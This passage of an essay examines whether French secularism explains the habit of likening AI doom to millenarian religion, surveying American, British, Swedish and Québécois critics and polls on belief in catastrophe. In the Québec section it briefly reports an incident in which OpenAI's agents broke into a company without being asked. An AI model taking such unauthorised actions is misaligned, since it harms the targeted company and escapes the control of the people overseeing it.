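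Of the four countries, only France had laïcité in the sense of the 1905 law. Germany and Austria give churches a public status, and Belgium pays ministers of recognised faiths. Belgium had also added laïcité to the convictions it recognised. If countries with such different arrangements adopted similar policies on sects, laïcité is unlikely to be the main cause of the French policy. Laïcité might even count against that policy, since a state that is barred from recognising any religion is badly placed to say which ones are legitimate.

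Hostility to small religious groups in France is also older than the separation of church and state. Dierkens and Morelli, both unbelievers, recall that people in the nineteenth century accused French Protestants of being fanatics who abducted girls, bought consciences and spied for the king of England. Someone also called them a "religious mould", meaning the kind that grows on bread. France was then largely Catholic, and the state still paid the clergy. Dierkens and Morelli find much the same accusations against the early Christians.

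They conclude, while admitting they exaggerate, that a *secte* differs from a religion only in lacking power. On that view, the label depends on a group's standing with the authorities. Doomers would then lose the label as soon as enough ministers shared their worry, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

The critics of AI doom discussed earlier mostly use the terms of church history and of the quarrel over communism. The blurb of Ganascia's book uses the word "millenarianism", de Ganay and Gillot wrote of prophecy in an official parliamentary report, and Durano wrote of heresy. The policy on *sectes* has a different vocabulary, of gurus, mental manipulation and families losing touch with their children, which suggests that the critics did not take their case directly from it. Prévost's publisher comes closest to that vocabulary, with its remark about the eccentric spiritualities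 of Silicon Valley. The critics accuse people of believing something false or distorted, whereas the law on *sectes* concerns people who harm their followers.

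## The same comparison in other countries

The religion comparison appeared earlier in the United States than in France. An American scholar of religion published a detailed version in 2008, nine years before Ganascia's book, and Americans of opposed politics have used it since. If French secular culture had produced the comparison, we would expect it to have appeared later or received less attention elsewhere. Countries may still differ in who makes the comparison and why.

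### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

In the early 2000s, Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, first noticed apocalyptic language in writing about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books on robotics and AI, which lent these ideas the authority of science.

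The most important of these books were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both expected computers to improve exponentially until they equalled human beings and soon far surpassed them. In their view, people could keep up only by moving their minds into machines. The new society would then spread across the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire".

Geraci compared these books with ancient texts such as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, Paul's first letter to the Corinthians and the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the result as four parallels.

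| Parallel | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided universe | Good against evil, heaven against earth | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer because evil rules | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| A glorious new world | A new heaven and a new earth | A universe of computation |
| Transformed inhabitants | Believers in purified bodies | Human minds uploaded into machines |

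Geraci also finds the same order of events in Revelation and in the AI authors' predictions. In Revelation, the thousand-year reign comes before the old world passes away and the New Jerusalem appears. The AI authors expect technology to bring a paradise on Earth first and to overthrow biological life later. Delumeau's strict definition of millenarianism requires an earthly paradise, so the word suits Moravec and Kurzweil well.

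For his book of the same title, Geraci (2010) interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game *Second Life*, among others. The interviews partly meet Arendt's complaint about scholars who never listen to what believers say. They cannot show that anyone took the hope of escaping death from the Bible, since many people who have never read an apocalyptic text also want to avoid dying. Geraci's article *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic Ai* (2010) claims more broadly that the belief in uploading results from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western cultures. France inherited those ideas too, so this explanation would cover French transhumanists without reference to laïcité.

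In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci calls apocalyptic believers fundamentally optimistic. He adds that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are more correctly "eschatological", because they show the end of the world and no new world after it. By this distinction AI doom is eschatological rather than apocalyptic, and a critic who cites Geraci against the doomers attributes to him a claim he did not make.

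*AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), a report for the Associated Press, gives Geraci's more recent view. Geraci thinks the language has hardly changed since he began, but "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere". He attributes this partly to money. The fantasy did not earn much twenty years ago, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now has a financial incentive to say that AI of general human ability is close. Geraci also believes that human beings are inherently religious, and that people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion may be looking for transcendence in machines. Prévost would agree with the remark about money, and Geraci's view of religion is close to Aron's account of secular religions as substitutes for a vanished faith.

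Geraci also has doubts about the forecasts. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he observes that prophetic books have a poor record of producing apocalyptic outcomes, and that the champions of godlike machines do not really address how large a leap they are proposing. But he does not use the religious parallel to refute the forecasts or to accuse anyone of superstition. Geraci and Robinson write that engineers who promise immortal minds are doing religious work and might come into conflict with other religious workers, but only as competitors.

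### What changed in India

Geraci's *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares the United States with India. He traces the American version partly to the Cold War. Films and scientists treated a war with the Soviet Union as a catastrophe, but many American Christians thought the coming Kingdom of God would justify it and even required it. In Geraci's account, robotics and AI researchers adopted this expectation of a better world and combined it with technologies from science fiction.

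Transhumanist ideas later reached India. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, scientists and futurists there revised these ideas and showed what traditional Hindu values could add to them. Geraci recommends tempering the apocalyptic approach to AI with alternatives like this one.

India therefore shows that the hope can gain a following in a country where few people are Christian. The Indian case is less informative about critics, because the person who calls the hope apocalyptic is still an American professor. Finding out whether Indian secularists dismiss AI doom as a religion would require reading their own writing.

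### One charge, opposite policies

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that the movement against AI risk had become a cult, and placed it in a long Western tradition of millenarian sects that await an apocalypse. He did not want such beliefs to determine AI laws. He also argued, without relying on the comparison to religion, that AI is code that people write and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Durano, a Catholic with quite different politics, makes almost the same objection, and the same reply applies to both.

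Andreessen's own writing can also be compared to religion, as he compared the doomers' views. In *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in The Immanent Frame, Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin, remarks on the "creedal note" in his techno-optimist manifesto of the same year. He repeats the words "we believe" and says that technology, and AI in particular, will let people become fully human.

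The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru direct the comparison at people like Andreessen. They call the AI industry's outlook "TESCREALism", after the initials of seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism. Van Geuns reports that their influential essay traces these ideologies to eugenics. AI companies promise safety through "alignment", which means making AI systems act on human values. Torres and Gebru reply that if the values are those of Silicon Valley's engineers, alignment is the greatest danger.

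Torres sets out the religious side of the case in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley believes digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones, and that many also think they should. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, regards digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Richard Sutton says that people should embrace and prepare for their succession by AI rather than resist it.

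These beliefs include the promise of a better world, which AI doom lacks, but Torres still considers the ideology an existential threat no less serious than thermonuclear war. Torres argues that people should work to stop it as urgently as they would a killer asteroid, but does not specify how and mentions no law or treaty.

The argument becomes strained when Torres adds Eliezer Yudkowsky to the list. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that people don't face this choice now, and he opposes building such machines in the near future. He is one of the best-known opponents of superintelligence, but a reader who remembered only the label would think he promotes it.

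Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped lead a 2023 campaign for a pause in training powerful AI systems. He told Fauria that the heads of the four big American AI companies were modern-day prophets with four versions of the Gospel, each preaching that the technology is so dangerous that he alone must build it. Tegmark called the companies' race a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God, and said that the scientific case for theories like Kurzweil's was no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. His campaigning shows that he does not dismiss AI doom himself.

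Dylan Baker, who left Google for an institute that studies the harmful impacts of AI, dismisses the idea of AI doom. He thinks people in the industry are detached from reality and probably took their ideas from the science fiction of their youth. He compares them to people who turn to cults when the future looks frightening, but with billions of dollars to act on their ideas.

Andreessen, Torres, Tegmark and Baker are all arguing about the same few Californian companies, and all of them use religious comparisons as criticism. Andreessen wants AI to develop faster, Torres wants to stop an ideology that welcomes human extinction, Tegmark wants regulation because he fears the machines, and Baker thinks that fear is itself a fantasy. It would be hard to guess their views on AI from their views on its religious character. The same is true in France, where de Ganay and Gillot wanted light regulation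 and a national industry, while Hadjadji and Tesquet wanted people to resist data centres.

Torres came to the comparison from a background in American religion. The Immanent Frame article describes a childhood full of evangelical apocalypticism, followed by a period in the New Atheism, a movement of the mid-2000s that campaigned against religious "delusions", and then some years of commitment to the AI future. Torres left that too, and now uses the phrase "ardent apostate". Someone who has left one community that awaited the end will recognise another quickly, perhaps too quickly. Van Geuns thinks the urge to rescue dupes usually hides more than it reveals. She calls "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost", meaning that it shows where to look when people announce a new age.

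### A humanist chaplain and the pastors

Greg Epstein is the closest American counterpart to a French secular rationalist, though the resemblance is limited. He is an atheist and the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, where he advises students and staff much as a priest or rabbi might. He trained as secular humanist clergy under Sherwin Wine, a rabbi who did not believe in God. Allard wanted the separation of church and state to free people from religion, whereas Epstein serves unbelievers by deliberately copying what religious leaders do for their congregations.

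Epstein's article *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*, begins with Anthony Levandowski's church. Levandowski registered it with the American tax authorities and told them that it would worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining funds of just over $172,000 to a civil rights organisation, and announced in November 2023 that he was starting again with a couple of thousand followers. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who says he thinks of the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Levandowski and Cannon both accept the word "religion" for their beliefs, so neither case needs a theory of hidden religion.

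Epstein's other example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky founded. A user called Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wishes it had been built sooner, so that it could have helped more people. To motivate people before it exists, it tortures forever anyone who heard about it and did not do everything possible to build it. Yudkowsky eventually banned the subject, saying that the discussion had caused some readers psychological damage.

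Epstein calls the Basilisk "AI hell", which is accurate enough. But he also ranks it above Levandowski's church as an attempt to organise a community of belief, although it is an argument that frightened some readers of a forum and has no members or worship. He concedes that many who imagine such things may not be entirely serious. The Basilisk is also a poor guide to AI doom, because it punishes unbelief, while the machine in the doomers' argument is indifferent to what people believe.

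Epstein traces all this to the fear of death and the wish to control what nobody can control. He recommends caring for others, enjoying good company and accepting that life ends. His advice may be good, but it applies mainly to people who want to live forever. A person who thinks that AI may kill their children within ten years has a more ordinary reason to be afraid.

Some American Christians take the end of the world literally. In September 2026 Correio Braziliense reported on several pastors who connect AI with biblical prophecy. Philip Anthony Mitchell, an influential pastor in Atlanta, says that AI will have a central role in the end times. Greg Laurie, who leads a very large church, thinks it quite possible that AI will play a part in them, and Mike Signorelli calls it an integral part of how the Antichrist arrives. Some believers identify AI with the second beast of Revelation, a false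 prophet who tricks humanity into worshipping the Antichrist.

About four in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2022 that they were living in the end times, so this is more than a fringe audience. Two scholars the newspaper consulted attribute the interest to social stress. Noreen Herzfeld says that talk of the end flourishes in times of great change because it lets people feel that events are part of God's plan. Jeffrey Pugh recalls that his grandmother thought Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. During the Cold War that role went to the Soviet Union, and after the attacks of September 2001 some Christians gave it to Islam.

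An American sceptic can argue from Pugh's list that believers have fitted each new fear into the same story and been wrong every time. This argument works against a pastor who derives the danger from Revelation, but not against a forecaster who derives it from the behaviour of machines. In the same way, Pugh's grandmother's mistake about Roosevelt has no bearing on whether the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

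Someone who takes the prophecy literally may accept that AI is terribly dangerous and still see no need for a treaty to prevent the disaster. Stephen Driscoll, an Australian pastor who has written a book on AI, considers AI a plausible candidate for the Antichrist, although he does not think predicting the future is the best use of the Bible. His model is Daniel, who could not stop the empires of his time but could live well and obey God under them.

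*Prompts and Prayers* (Chereș, Groza and colleagues, 2026) found similar ideas in a collection of 2,051 texts from six communities on the discussion site Reddit, one of them for Christians and several for technology enthusiasts. The researchers used a language model to extract the religious or spiritual points and group them into themes. Users described AI as a god, a saviour, a demon or the Antichrist, and one warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy" whose scriptures were policy documents and risk assessments. The researchers found the texts by searching for phrases such as "AI god" and "worship AI", so the collection shows what people say when they connect AI with religion, but not how often they do so.

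### Britain and its last millenarians

The British are about as detached from religion as the French, but England still has an established church, headed by the king. If France's legal separation of church and state encouraged critics to compare AI doom to millenarian religion, we would expect British critics to make the comparison less often.

Scholars outside France have often made the same comparison. In April 2018 the research centre CenSAMM held a conference on AI and the apocalypse in Bedford, in a marquee on a lawn that had belonged to the Panacea Society. This millenarian group was founded in 1919 around Mabel Barltrop, whose followers believed that she was the daughter of God and that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford. Its last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after spending most of her life waiting for Christ to return. According to Geraci and Robinson, the society then became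 a charity, which set up CenSAMM. The society's money therefore paid for British scholars to discuss whether AI enthusiasts were millenarians.

The anthropologist Beth Singler and Geraci gave the two keynote lectures. In the essay that came out of hers, Singler argues that anxiety is at the root of both the existential hope and the existential fear in apocalyptic visions of AI. Her argument accounts for both optimists and doomers more convincingly than most French critics do, since it does not require the doomers to expect a paradise. But tracing a fear to anxiety does little to show whether it is justified, since a man who worries about his health may examine himself more often than other people and find a real tumour.

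Singler does not use religion as an insult. When someone at a Christian festival in 2024 asked her whether AI would create "fake religions", she questioned the word "fake". She has also studied the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which people use online when a website's software happens to favour them, and she treats such expressions as evidence of how those people think about machines.

Syed Mustafa Ali, another speaker at Bedford, was much more hostile. He criticised Geraci for ignoring the history and politics of race and colonialism, and he regards talk of existential risk as a way of preserving global white dominance. Ali, a British critic, classifies the forecast as apocalyptic and rejects it because of whose interests it serves, much as Hadjadji and Tesquet do.

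The philosopher John Gray had already made a similar argument to a wider public. In *Black Mass* (2007), a book about politics rather than AI, he argued that modern utopian movements, from the Jacobins to the Americans who hoped to remake Iraq, carried on Christian apocalyptic belief in secular form. Gray is an atheist, but he thinks that secular humanists inherited their faith in progress from Christianity without noticing. He therefore agrees with Aron about communism but turns the same argument against the Enlightenment, which Aron was defending. Britain's tradition of finding religion in secular doctrines, which includes Cohn before Gray, developed without an equivalent of the French law of 1905.

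### Prophets who deny it

*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) is a more recent paper by a media scholar, a specialist in the Hebrew Bible and a philosopher working in Sweden and Austria, published in a Cambridge University Press journal. It examines posts, interviews, books and press articles by prominent people in AI, starting with those most visible in the international press in 2023. Its "AI prophets" include Kurzweil, Altman, Elon Musk, Hinton, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The paper argues that these people speak like the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, mostly without intending to, and gain authority from a pattern that audiences half remember.

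In their best parallel, Lagerkvist and colleagues compare Harari's warning that AI might extinguish consciousness and leave the universe in utter darkness with a poem in which the prophet Jeremiah looks at the heavens and finds no light. They also point out that a biblical prophet of doom was a reason for hope, because his presence meant that people might still avert the disaster. This describes most doomers better than anything in Revelation does, and it matches the avertive type that CenSAMM borrows from Wessinger.

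Other parallels are weak. Altman told an interviewer what "we'll see in the coming years", and the paper connects this with the Hebrew words for a prophet as one who sees. It admits that the phrase may sound commonplace but argues that what matters is who is speaking. Authority alone does not make the phrase prophetic, though, since a weather forecaster also has authority and speaks of what people will see tomorrow.

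Harari denies that he is a prophet, and Lagerkvist and colleagues answer that the biblical prophet Amos denied it too. Since this answer makes even a denial fit the comparison, nothing Harari could say would count against it. Spadaro complained that Thiel's reasoning was closed to objections in the same way.

Lagerkvist and colleagues distinguish Geraci's apocalypticism, which ends in rebirth, from the recent mood of calamity and extinction, a distinction that French critics often blur. They treat cheerful voices such as Andreessen's as exceptions today. They question how the AI industry turns prophecy into power and revenue, and they observe that stories of catastrophe seem to attract investment, but they do not claim to have refuted the forecasts. One biblical test of a false prophet is whether the prediction fails, so they conclude that true AI prophets will be known only when their predictions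 come true, a test that is impractical for forecasts of human extinction because no one would survive to confirm them.

Lagerkvist's part of the work belongs to a Lund University research programme on the apocalyptic imaginary, led by the theologian Jayne Svenungsson. Swedes are among the least religious people in Europe, and Sweden had a Lutheran state church until 2000. The comparison evidently thrives in theology departments there.

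### Québec

Québec should be a good test of the claim about France, because it shares France's language and its principle of laïcité but is on another continent. In 2019 it passed a law on state laïcité that forbids some public employees, including teachers in state schools, from wearing religious symbols at work. Yet Montréal is also home to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and now one of the world's most prominent scientists warning that people could lose control of AI.

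*Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025) comes from the Université de Montréal, where Bengio is a professor, but it could have been published in Paris. It warns readers about the true motives of the singularity's "messiahs" and describes partisans who spread their ideas with almost religious zeal. Leroux and Larivée deliberately call AI's early successes "miracles". They explain the choice in purely secular, rationalist terms: a feat looks supernatural until somebody explains it, and the number of people who believe in miracles does not prove that a divine power exists.

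Leroux and Larivée spend most of the article judging the singularity by three standards from the philosophy of science. They take from Thomas Kuhn the idea that science renews itself when unsolved puzzles pile up, and object that an age of all-knowing robots would have no puzzles left. They take from Robert Merton the norm that scientists should be disinterested, which people with products to sell don't meet. Their third standard is Karl Popper's rule that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. They complain that the singularity has so many versions and predicted dates that no fact could count against it.

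Their own evidence refutes the last objection. They report that the writer Vernor Vinge first predicted the singularity for 2023, and it did not happen. It is confusing that forecasters give different dates, but each dated forecast can be proved wrong. Larivée had already applied Popper's rule to psychoanalysis, so he did not devise the test specially for AI.

Leroux and Larivée also argue that more computing power makes a machine faster but not more intelligent, that AI cannot produce anything outside the data people give it, and that it is dangerous only when people use it with malicious intent. But in the incident Durano reports, OpenAI's agents broke into a company although nobody had asked them to. Leroux and Larivée also cite Bengio's remark, from a 2019 publication, that a two-year-old child easily surpasses neural networks. They don't mention his later warnings in that passage.

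The example of Québec only slightly weakens the idea that a French-speaking, laïque society must dismiss warnings of AI doom. Bengio is one man, he works in an international field whose language is English, and experts in neural networks have their own reasons for fear or confidence. The 2019 law is also too recent to have shaped the thinking of anyone who writes about AI. Leroux and Larivée cannot count as independent evidence that such a society produces the religion comparison, because they say they built on Ganascia's book. Their article may show only that a French book found readers in Montréal.

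### What is left for France

Leroux and Larivée take the names of Kurzweil, Moravec, Hugo de Garis and Kevin Warwick from Ganascia, and Geraci had analysed the same four. Geraci, a professor of religion in New York, and Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, read the same popular books and both thought of the end of the world. The simplest explanation is that something in the books prompts that thought. Kurzweil eventually said yes when Fauria asked him whether AI was his religion.

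Andreessen and Baker say "cult". French critics seldom use the equivalent, *secte*, perhaps because of its official meaning, and prefer "millenarianism", "prophecy" and "heresy". But Andreessen also uses "millenarian", and these texts are too few to establish a national habit.

A more likely difference is the political target. American critics attack their own industry, regulators or former friends, whereas for French critics the believers are rich foreigners. A French author can therefore combine the religion comparison with a defence of European democracy, as Hadjadji and Tesquet do, or of a national industry, as de Ganay and Gillot do. The difference is geographical, so critics in Germany or Spain are presumably in the same position.

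The critics' professions may also differ. The American, British and Swedish texts come largely from people who study religion for a living, such as Geraci, Singler, van Geuns and Scheuer. They find the resemblance interesting but seldom think it settles anything. The best-known French texts come from a computer scientist, a neurobiologist, journalists and members of parliament, who more often treat a resemblance to religion as a fault. If this pattern held in a larger sample, the French comparison would be more dismissive on average because of who makes it. There are exceptions, such as Obadia, a French scholar of religion who is as careful as any of the others, and Andreessen, an American investor who uses the comparison dismissively.

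Nobody has counted what share of French or American intellectuals describe AI doom as a religion, so the claim that the French are especially inclined to do so is an impression. Among the texts compared here, only the French ones include a parliamentary report with a heading on "dystopian prophetism", but one heading from 2017 is weak evidence of a national trait.

This comparison of countries is limited because it covers only a handful of places and relies on texts that stand out for their religious language. The countries are also not independent of one another. French authors read American ones and write about American companies, Québec borrows from Paris, and Geraci spoke in Bedford. On this evidence, French secular culture is not necessary for people to liken AI doom to millenarian religion, or to dismiss AI doom on that basis. It could still make either more common.

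| Country | Author | Standpoint | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Geraci | Scholar of religion | AI's promises follow the pattern of ancient apocalypses |
| United States | Andreessen | Investor in AI | Doomers are a cult and should not shape the law |
| United States | Torres, in Truthdig | Former evangelical and former believer in the AI future | The ideology is itself a threat to human survival |
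| United States | Tegmark, in Fauria | Physicist who fears uncontrolled AI | The companies are trying to build a God and need regulation |
| United States | Baker, in Fauria | Engineer who studies present harms | Both the hopes and the fears are fantasy |
| United States | Epstein | Atheist chaplain | Technology recycles religion to cope with death |
| United States | Mitchell, Laurie and Signorelli, in Correio Braziliense | Protestant pastors | AI may belong to the biblical end times |
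| Britain | Singler | Anthropologist | Anxiety produces both the hope and the fear |
| Britain | Ali | Critic of race and colonialism | Talk of existential risk protects white dominance |
| Britain | Gray | Atheist critic of progress | Utopian politics continues Christian apocalyptic belief |
| Sweden and Austria | Lagerkvist and colleagues | Media studies, biblical studies and philosophy | The industry draws power from prophecy; time will judge the predictions |
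| Québec | Leroux and Larivée | Defenders of scientific method | The singularity is pseudoscience |

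## What surveys show about secularity and belief in catastrophe

Polls provide mixed evidence on whether a secular population like France's is hard to frighten with catastrophes in general, as one might expect if secular culture makes people dismiss AI doom. In one international poll, the French were the least likely to expect the end of the world, but in another they were among the most likely to expect civilisation to collapse.

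### How many of the French have a religion

In 2019 and 2020 the statistical office Insee and the demographic institute Ined asked people aged 18 to 59 in metropolitan France, "Today, do you have a religion?" Drouhot, Simon and Tiberj report in *Religious diversity in France* (2023) that 51 per cent said they had none, 29 per cent were Catholic, 10 per cent were Muslim and 9 per cent belonged to other Christian churches. Of the Catholics, 8 per cent regularly attended a place of worship, or just over 2 per cent of the age group. According to Insee's *Affiliations et pratiques religieuses* (2023), 41 per cent of people aged 18 to 30 had a religion, compared with 56 per cent of those aged 51 to 59.

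These figures measure affiliation and practice, which do not reliably indicate secular rationalism. The survey also left out people over 59, who are probably more religious, so the share of all French adults without a religion is likely somewhat below 51 per cent.

### The end of the world

In March 2012 the polling company Ipsos asked 16,262 people in 21 countries whether they believed the world would end during their lifetime. On one reading of the Mayan calendar, it was due to end that year. According to Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* (2012), 14 per cent agreed overall. France had the lowest share of the 21 countries at 6 per cent, followed by Belgium (7 per cent) and Great Britain (8 per cent). Turkey and the United States had the highest at 22 per cent.

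The wording in Ipsos' *Mayan Prophecy* (2012) mentions neither God nor religion, though writers sometimes take the poll as a measure of religious belief. China Daily (2012) reported that Keren Gottfried, who managed the research, said respondents might be thinking of the hands of God, a natural disaster or a political event. A French atheist who expected a nuclear war to destroy the world should therefore also have agreed with the poll's statement. In 2012, hardly anyone in France expected the world to end soon for any reason.

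Ipsos also asked whether the Mayan calendar "marks the end of the world", and 10 per cent of the French agreed, the same as the international average. This is odd, because anyone who expects the world to end in 2012 should also expect it to end in their lifetime, and only 6 per cent said that. Some people may have thought the question was about what the calendar says, and others may have answered without much thought. Differences of a few points in such a poll therefore mean little, though the gap between France and the United States on the lifetime question is much larger. In Indonesia, a very religious country, 19 per cent expected the end in their lifetime but only 4 per cent accepted the Mayan version. Perhaps people who already believed in one account of the apocalypse were less inclined to accept another.

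In the United States, Pew Research Center polled 10,156 adults in April 2022, and 39 per cent said they were living in the end times. The share was 76 per cent in the historically Black Protestant churches and 63 per cent among evangelical Protestants, but 27 per cent among Catholics, only four points higher than the 23 per cent among people with no religious affiliation.

The small gap between American Catholics and the unaffiliated complicates any comparison with France. Protestants account for most of the difference between Americans who believe in the end times and those who don't, and France has few Protestants. The low French figure may be due as much to a Catholic past as to the loss of religion. But Catholicism can't be the whole explanation, since 19 per cent of people in Argentina and Mexico, both mainly Catholic, told Ipsos they expected the world to end in their lifetime.

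A rough calculation indicates how much religion might explain. If each religious group in France had answered Pew's question as the nearest American group did, about 27 per cent of the French would have said that we are living in the end times. This estimate matches other Christians with American Protestants (55 per cent) and Muslims with the smaller faiths that Pew groups together (29 per cent). Ipsos asked a more demanding question, and 22 per cent of Americans agreed, compared with 39 per cent for Pew's. Reducing the French estimate in the same proportion gives about 15 per cent, but the actual figure was 6 per cent. The 15 per cent is unreliable because the calculation mixes two questions asked ten years apart. Still, the gap suggests that something besides France's religious make-up kept the French figure low.

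### The collapse of civilisation

In October 2019 the polling company Ifop, working for the left-leaning French think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès, asked about a thousand people in each of five countries whether "civilisation as we know it today will collapse in the coming years". *La France : patrie de la collapsologie ?* (Cassely and Fourquet, 2020) reports that 65 per cent of French respondents agreed, compared with 71 per cent in Italy, 56 in Britain, 52 in the United States and 39 in Germany. Of all French respondents, 35 per cent expected the collapse within twenty years, nearly double the American and British shares.

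The title refers to collapsology, the study of how industrial civilisation might break down, which Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens popularised in a 2015 French book. Ifop left the word out of its question because many people did not know it and it might have put others off.

These answers need not contradict those of 2012, because a civilisation can collapse without the world ending, and "civilisation as we know it" is a vague phrase. Among the French who agreed, 32 per cent expected no sudden collapse, only a gradual worsening of living conditions. Another 27 per cent expected global warming and overconsumption to be the cause, 15 per cent uncontrolled migration, and 14 per cent civil war or growing social tension. Cassely and Fourquet treat agreement as a sign of general pessimism and a sense of national decline. Expecting hospitals and schools to keep getting worse is different from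 expecting an apocalypse. Even without the people who expected a gradual decline, about 44 per cent of the French agreed, a large share for a country supposedly immune to such ideas.

The French public can therefore believe in a secular catastrophe. The survey does not establish whether it believes in one caused by AI, since AI is not among the causes Cassely and Fourquet report and Ifop did the survey three years before ChatGPT was released. The results of a poll on AI could also vary widely depending on whether it asked about the end of the world, human extinction or a loss of control.

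Cassely and Fourquet break down the French answers by age, income, education and party, but not by religion, so their figures can't show whether unbelievers find collapse harder to believe in. Agreement was 50 per cent among the well-off and 75 per cent among people of modest means, though it fell to 64 per cent among the poorest. By education, it was highest among people with no diploma, at 73 per cent. Only 39 per cent of supporters of President Macron's party agreed, compared with 76 per cent of radical-left supporters and 74 per cent of far-right supporters. These differences suggest that people who are doing badly, or who distrust the government, find collapse easier to believe in.

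The pollsters Cassely and Fourquet use religious language themselves, writing of the "prophecy" of collapse, its "adepts" and the voters who "commune" in a dark vision of the future. This might be a small sign of a readiness to see religion in secular beliefs, though these words are also ordinary French metaphors. Unlike Bruckner, who used such terms to attack ecologists, the pollsters do not use them to argue that the fear is unfounded.

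### Divine and human causes

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, studied how expecting a catastrophe relates to wanting to prevent it. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then used it to survey 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious.

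The questionnaire covers five aspects of a belief about the end of the world, which UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* lists:

- how soon the end will come
- whether human beings will cause it
- whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

Each participant then read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of the harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a very large part of the national budget (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*).

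About a third of participants believed the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. People who thought a divine force would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. The researchers were puzzled that people who expected the end to be good were more tolerant of risk but also more supportive of extreme action.

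In practice, divine and human causes are hard to separate. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse*, a scholarly article on religious and secular views of the pandemic, notes that some believers think God punishes humanity through nature or technology. The American pastors in Correio Braziliense who expect the Antichrist to use AI also combine a divine plan with a human-made machine. Going by Billet's results, believing in the divine plan would make them less willing to act, and believing that the danger comes from a human-made machine would make them more worried.

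StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that participants without a religion scored lowest on believing that the end is near and that it has divine causes. They scored about the same as everyone else on believing that humans could cause a global catastrophe. Unbelief therefore did not seem to prevent people from accepting the kind of catastrophe that AI doom forecasts, one caused by humans. The belief that everything is in God's hands was associated with less willingness to act, and unbelievers did not hold it. But they also felt the end was further off, which was associated with less concern. These tendencies point in opposite directions, and the published summaries do not give the net effect on unbelievers' fear of AI.

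Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who expect the end in their lifetime tend to see risks such as AI as more severe and fear them more. But AI was only one example in the technological category, alongside disinformation, so a participant could have been worrying about disinformation instead. According to StudyFinds, beliefs about the end accounted for only about 15 per cent of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were. The researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but because they only observed people's answers, they couldn't tell whether people feared AI because they thought the end was near or came to think so after reading about AI.

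The evidence linking these beliefs to responses to risk comes only from Americans. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that the team did not test the link even in Canada, where people describe the end of the world in similar ways. Applying the finding to France would require a new survey.

### From countries to individuals

Even if a poll showed that people in secular countries fear AI less than people in religious ones, it would not necessarily follow that secular people fear AI less than religious people.

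| | Secular country | Religious country |
|---|---|---|
| Unbelievers who fear AI | 200 of 800 (25%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Believers who fear AI | 20 of 200 (10%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| Everyone who fears AI | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

In the secular country, 22 per cent of people are afraid, against 48 per cent in the religious one. Yet in both countries unbelievers are more likely than believers to be afraid, by 15 points. Something else must be making both groups more fearful in the religious country, perhaps its newspapers or the presence of AI companies whose heads keep talking about extinction. A pollster who had only the national figures in the bottom row would get the effect of unbelief backwards, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

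The same mistake is possible with age groups. In the Ifop poll, 59 per cent of French people under 35 expected civilisation to collapse, compared with 69 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. The young are also less religious, but these figures do not show that unbelief makes people less likely to expect collapse. They could be the same if the young people who did not expect it were mainly the religious ones.

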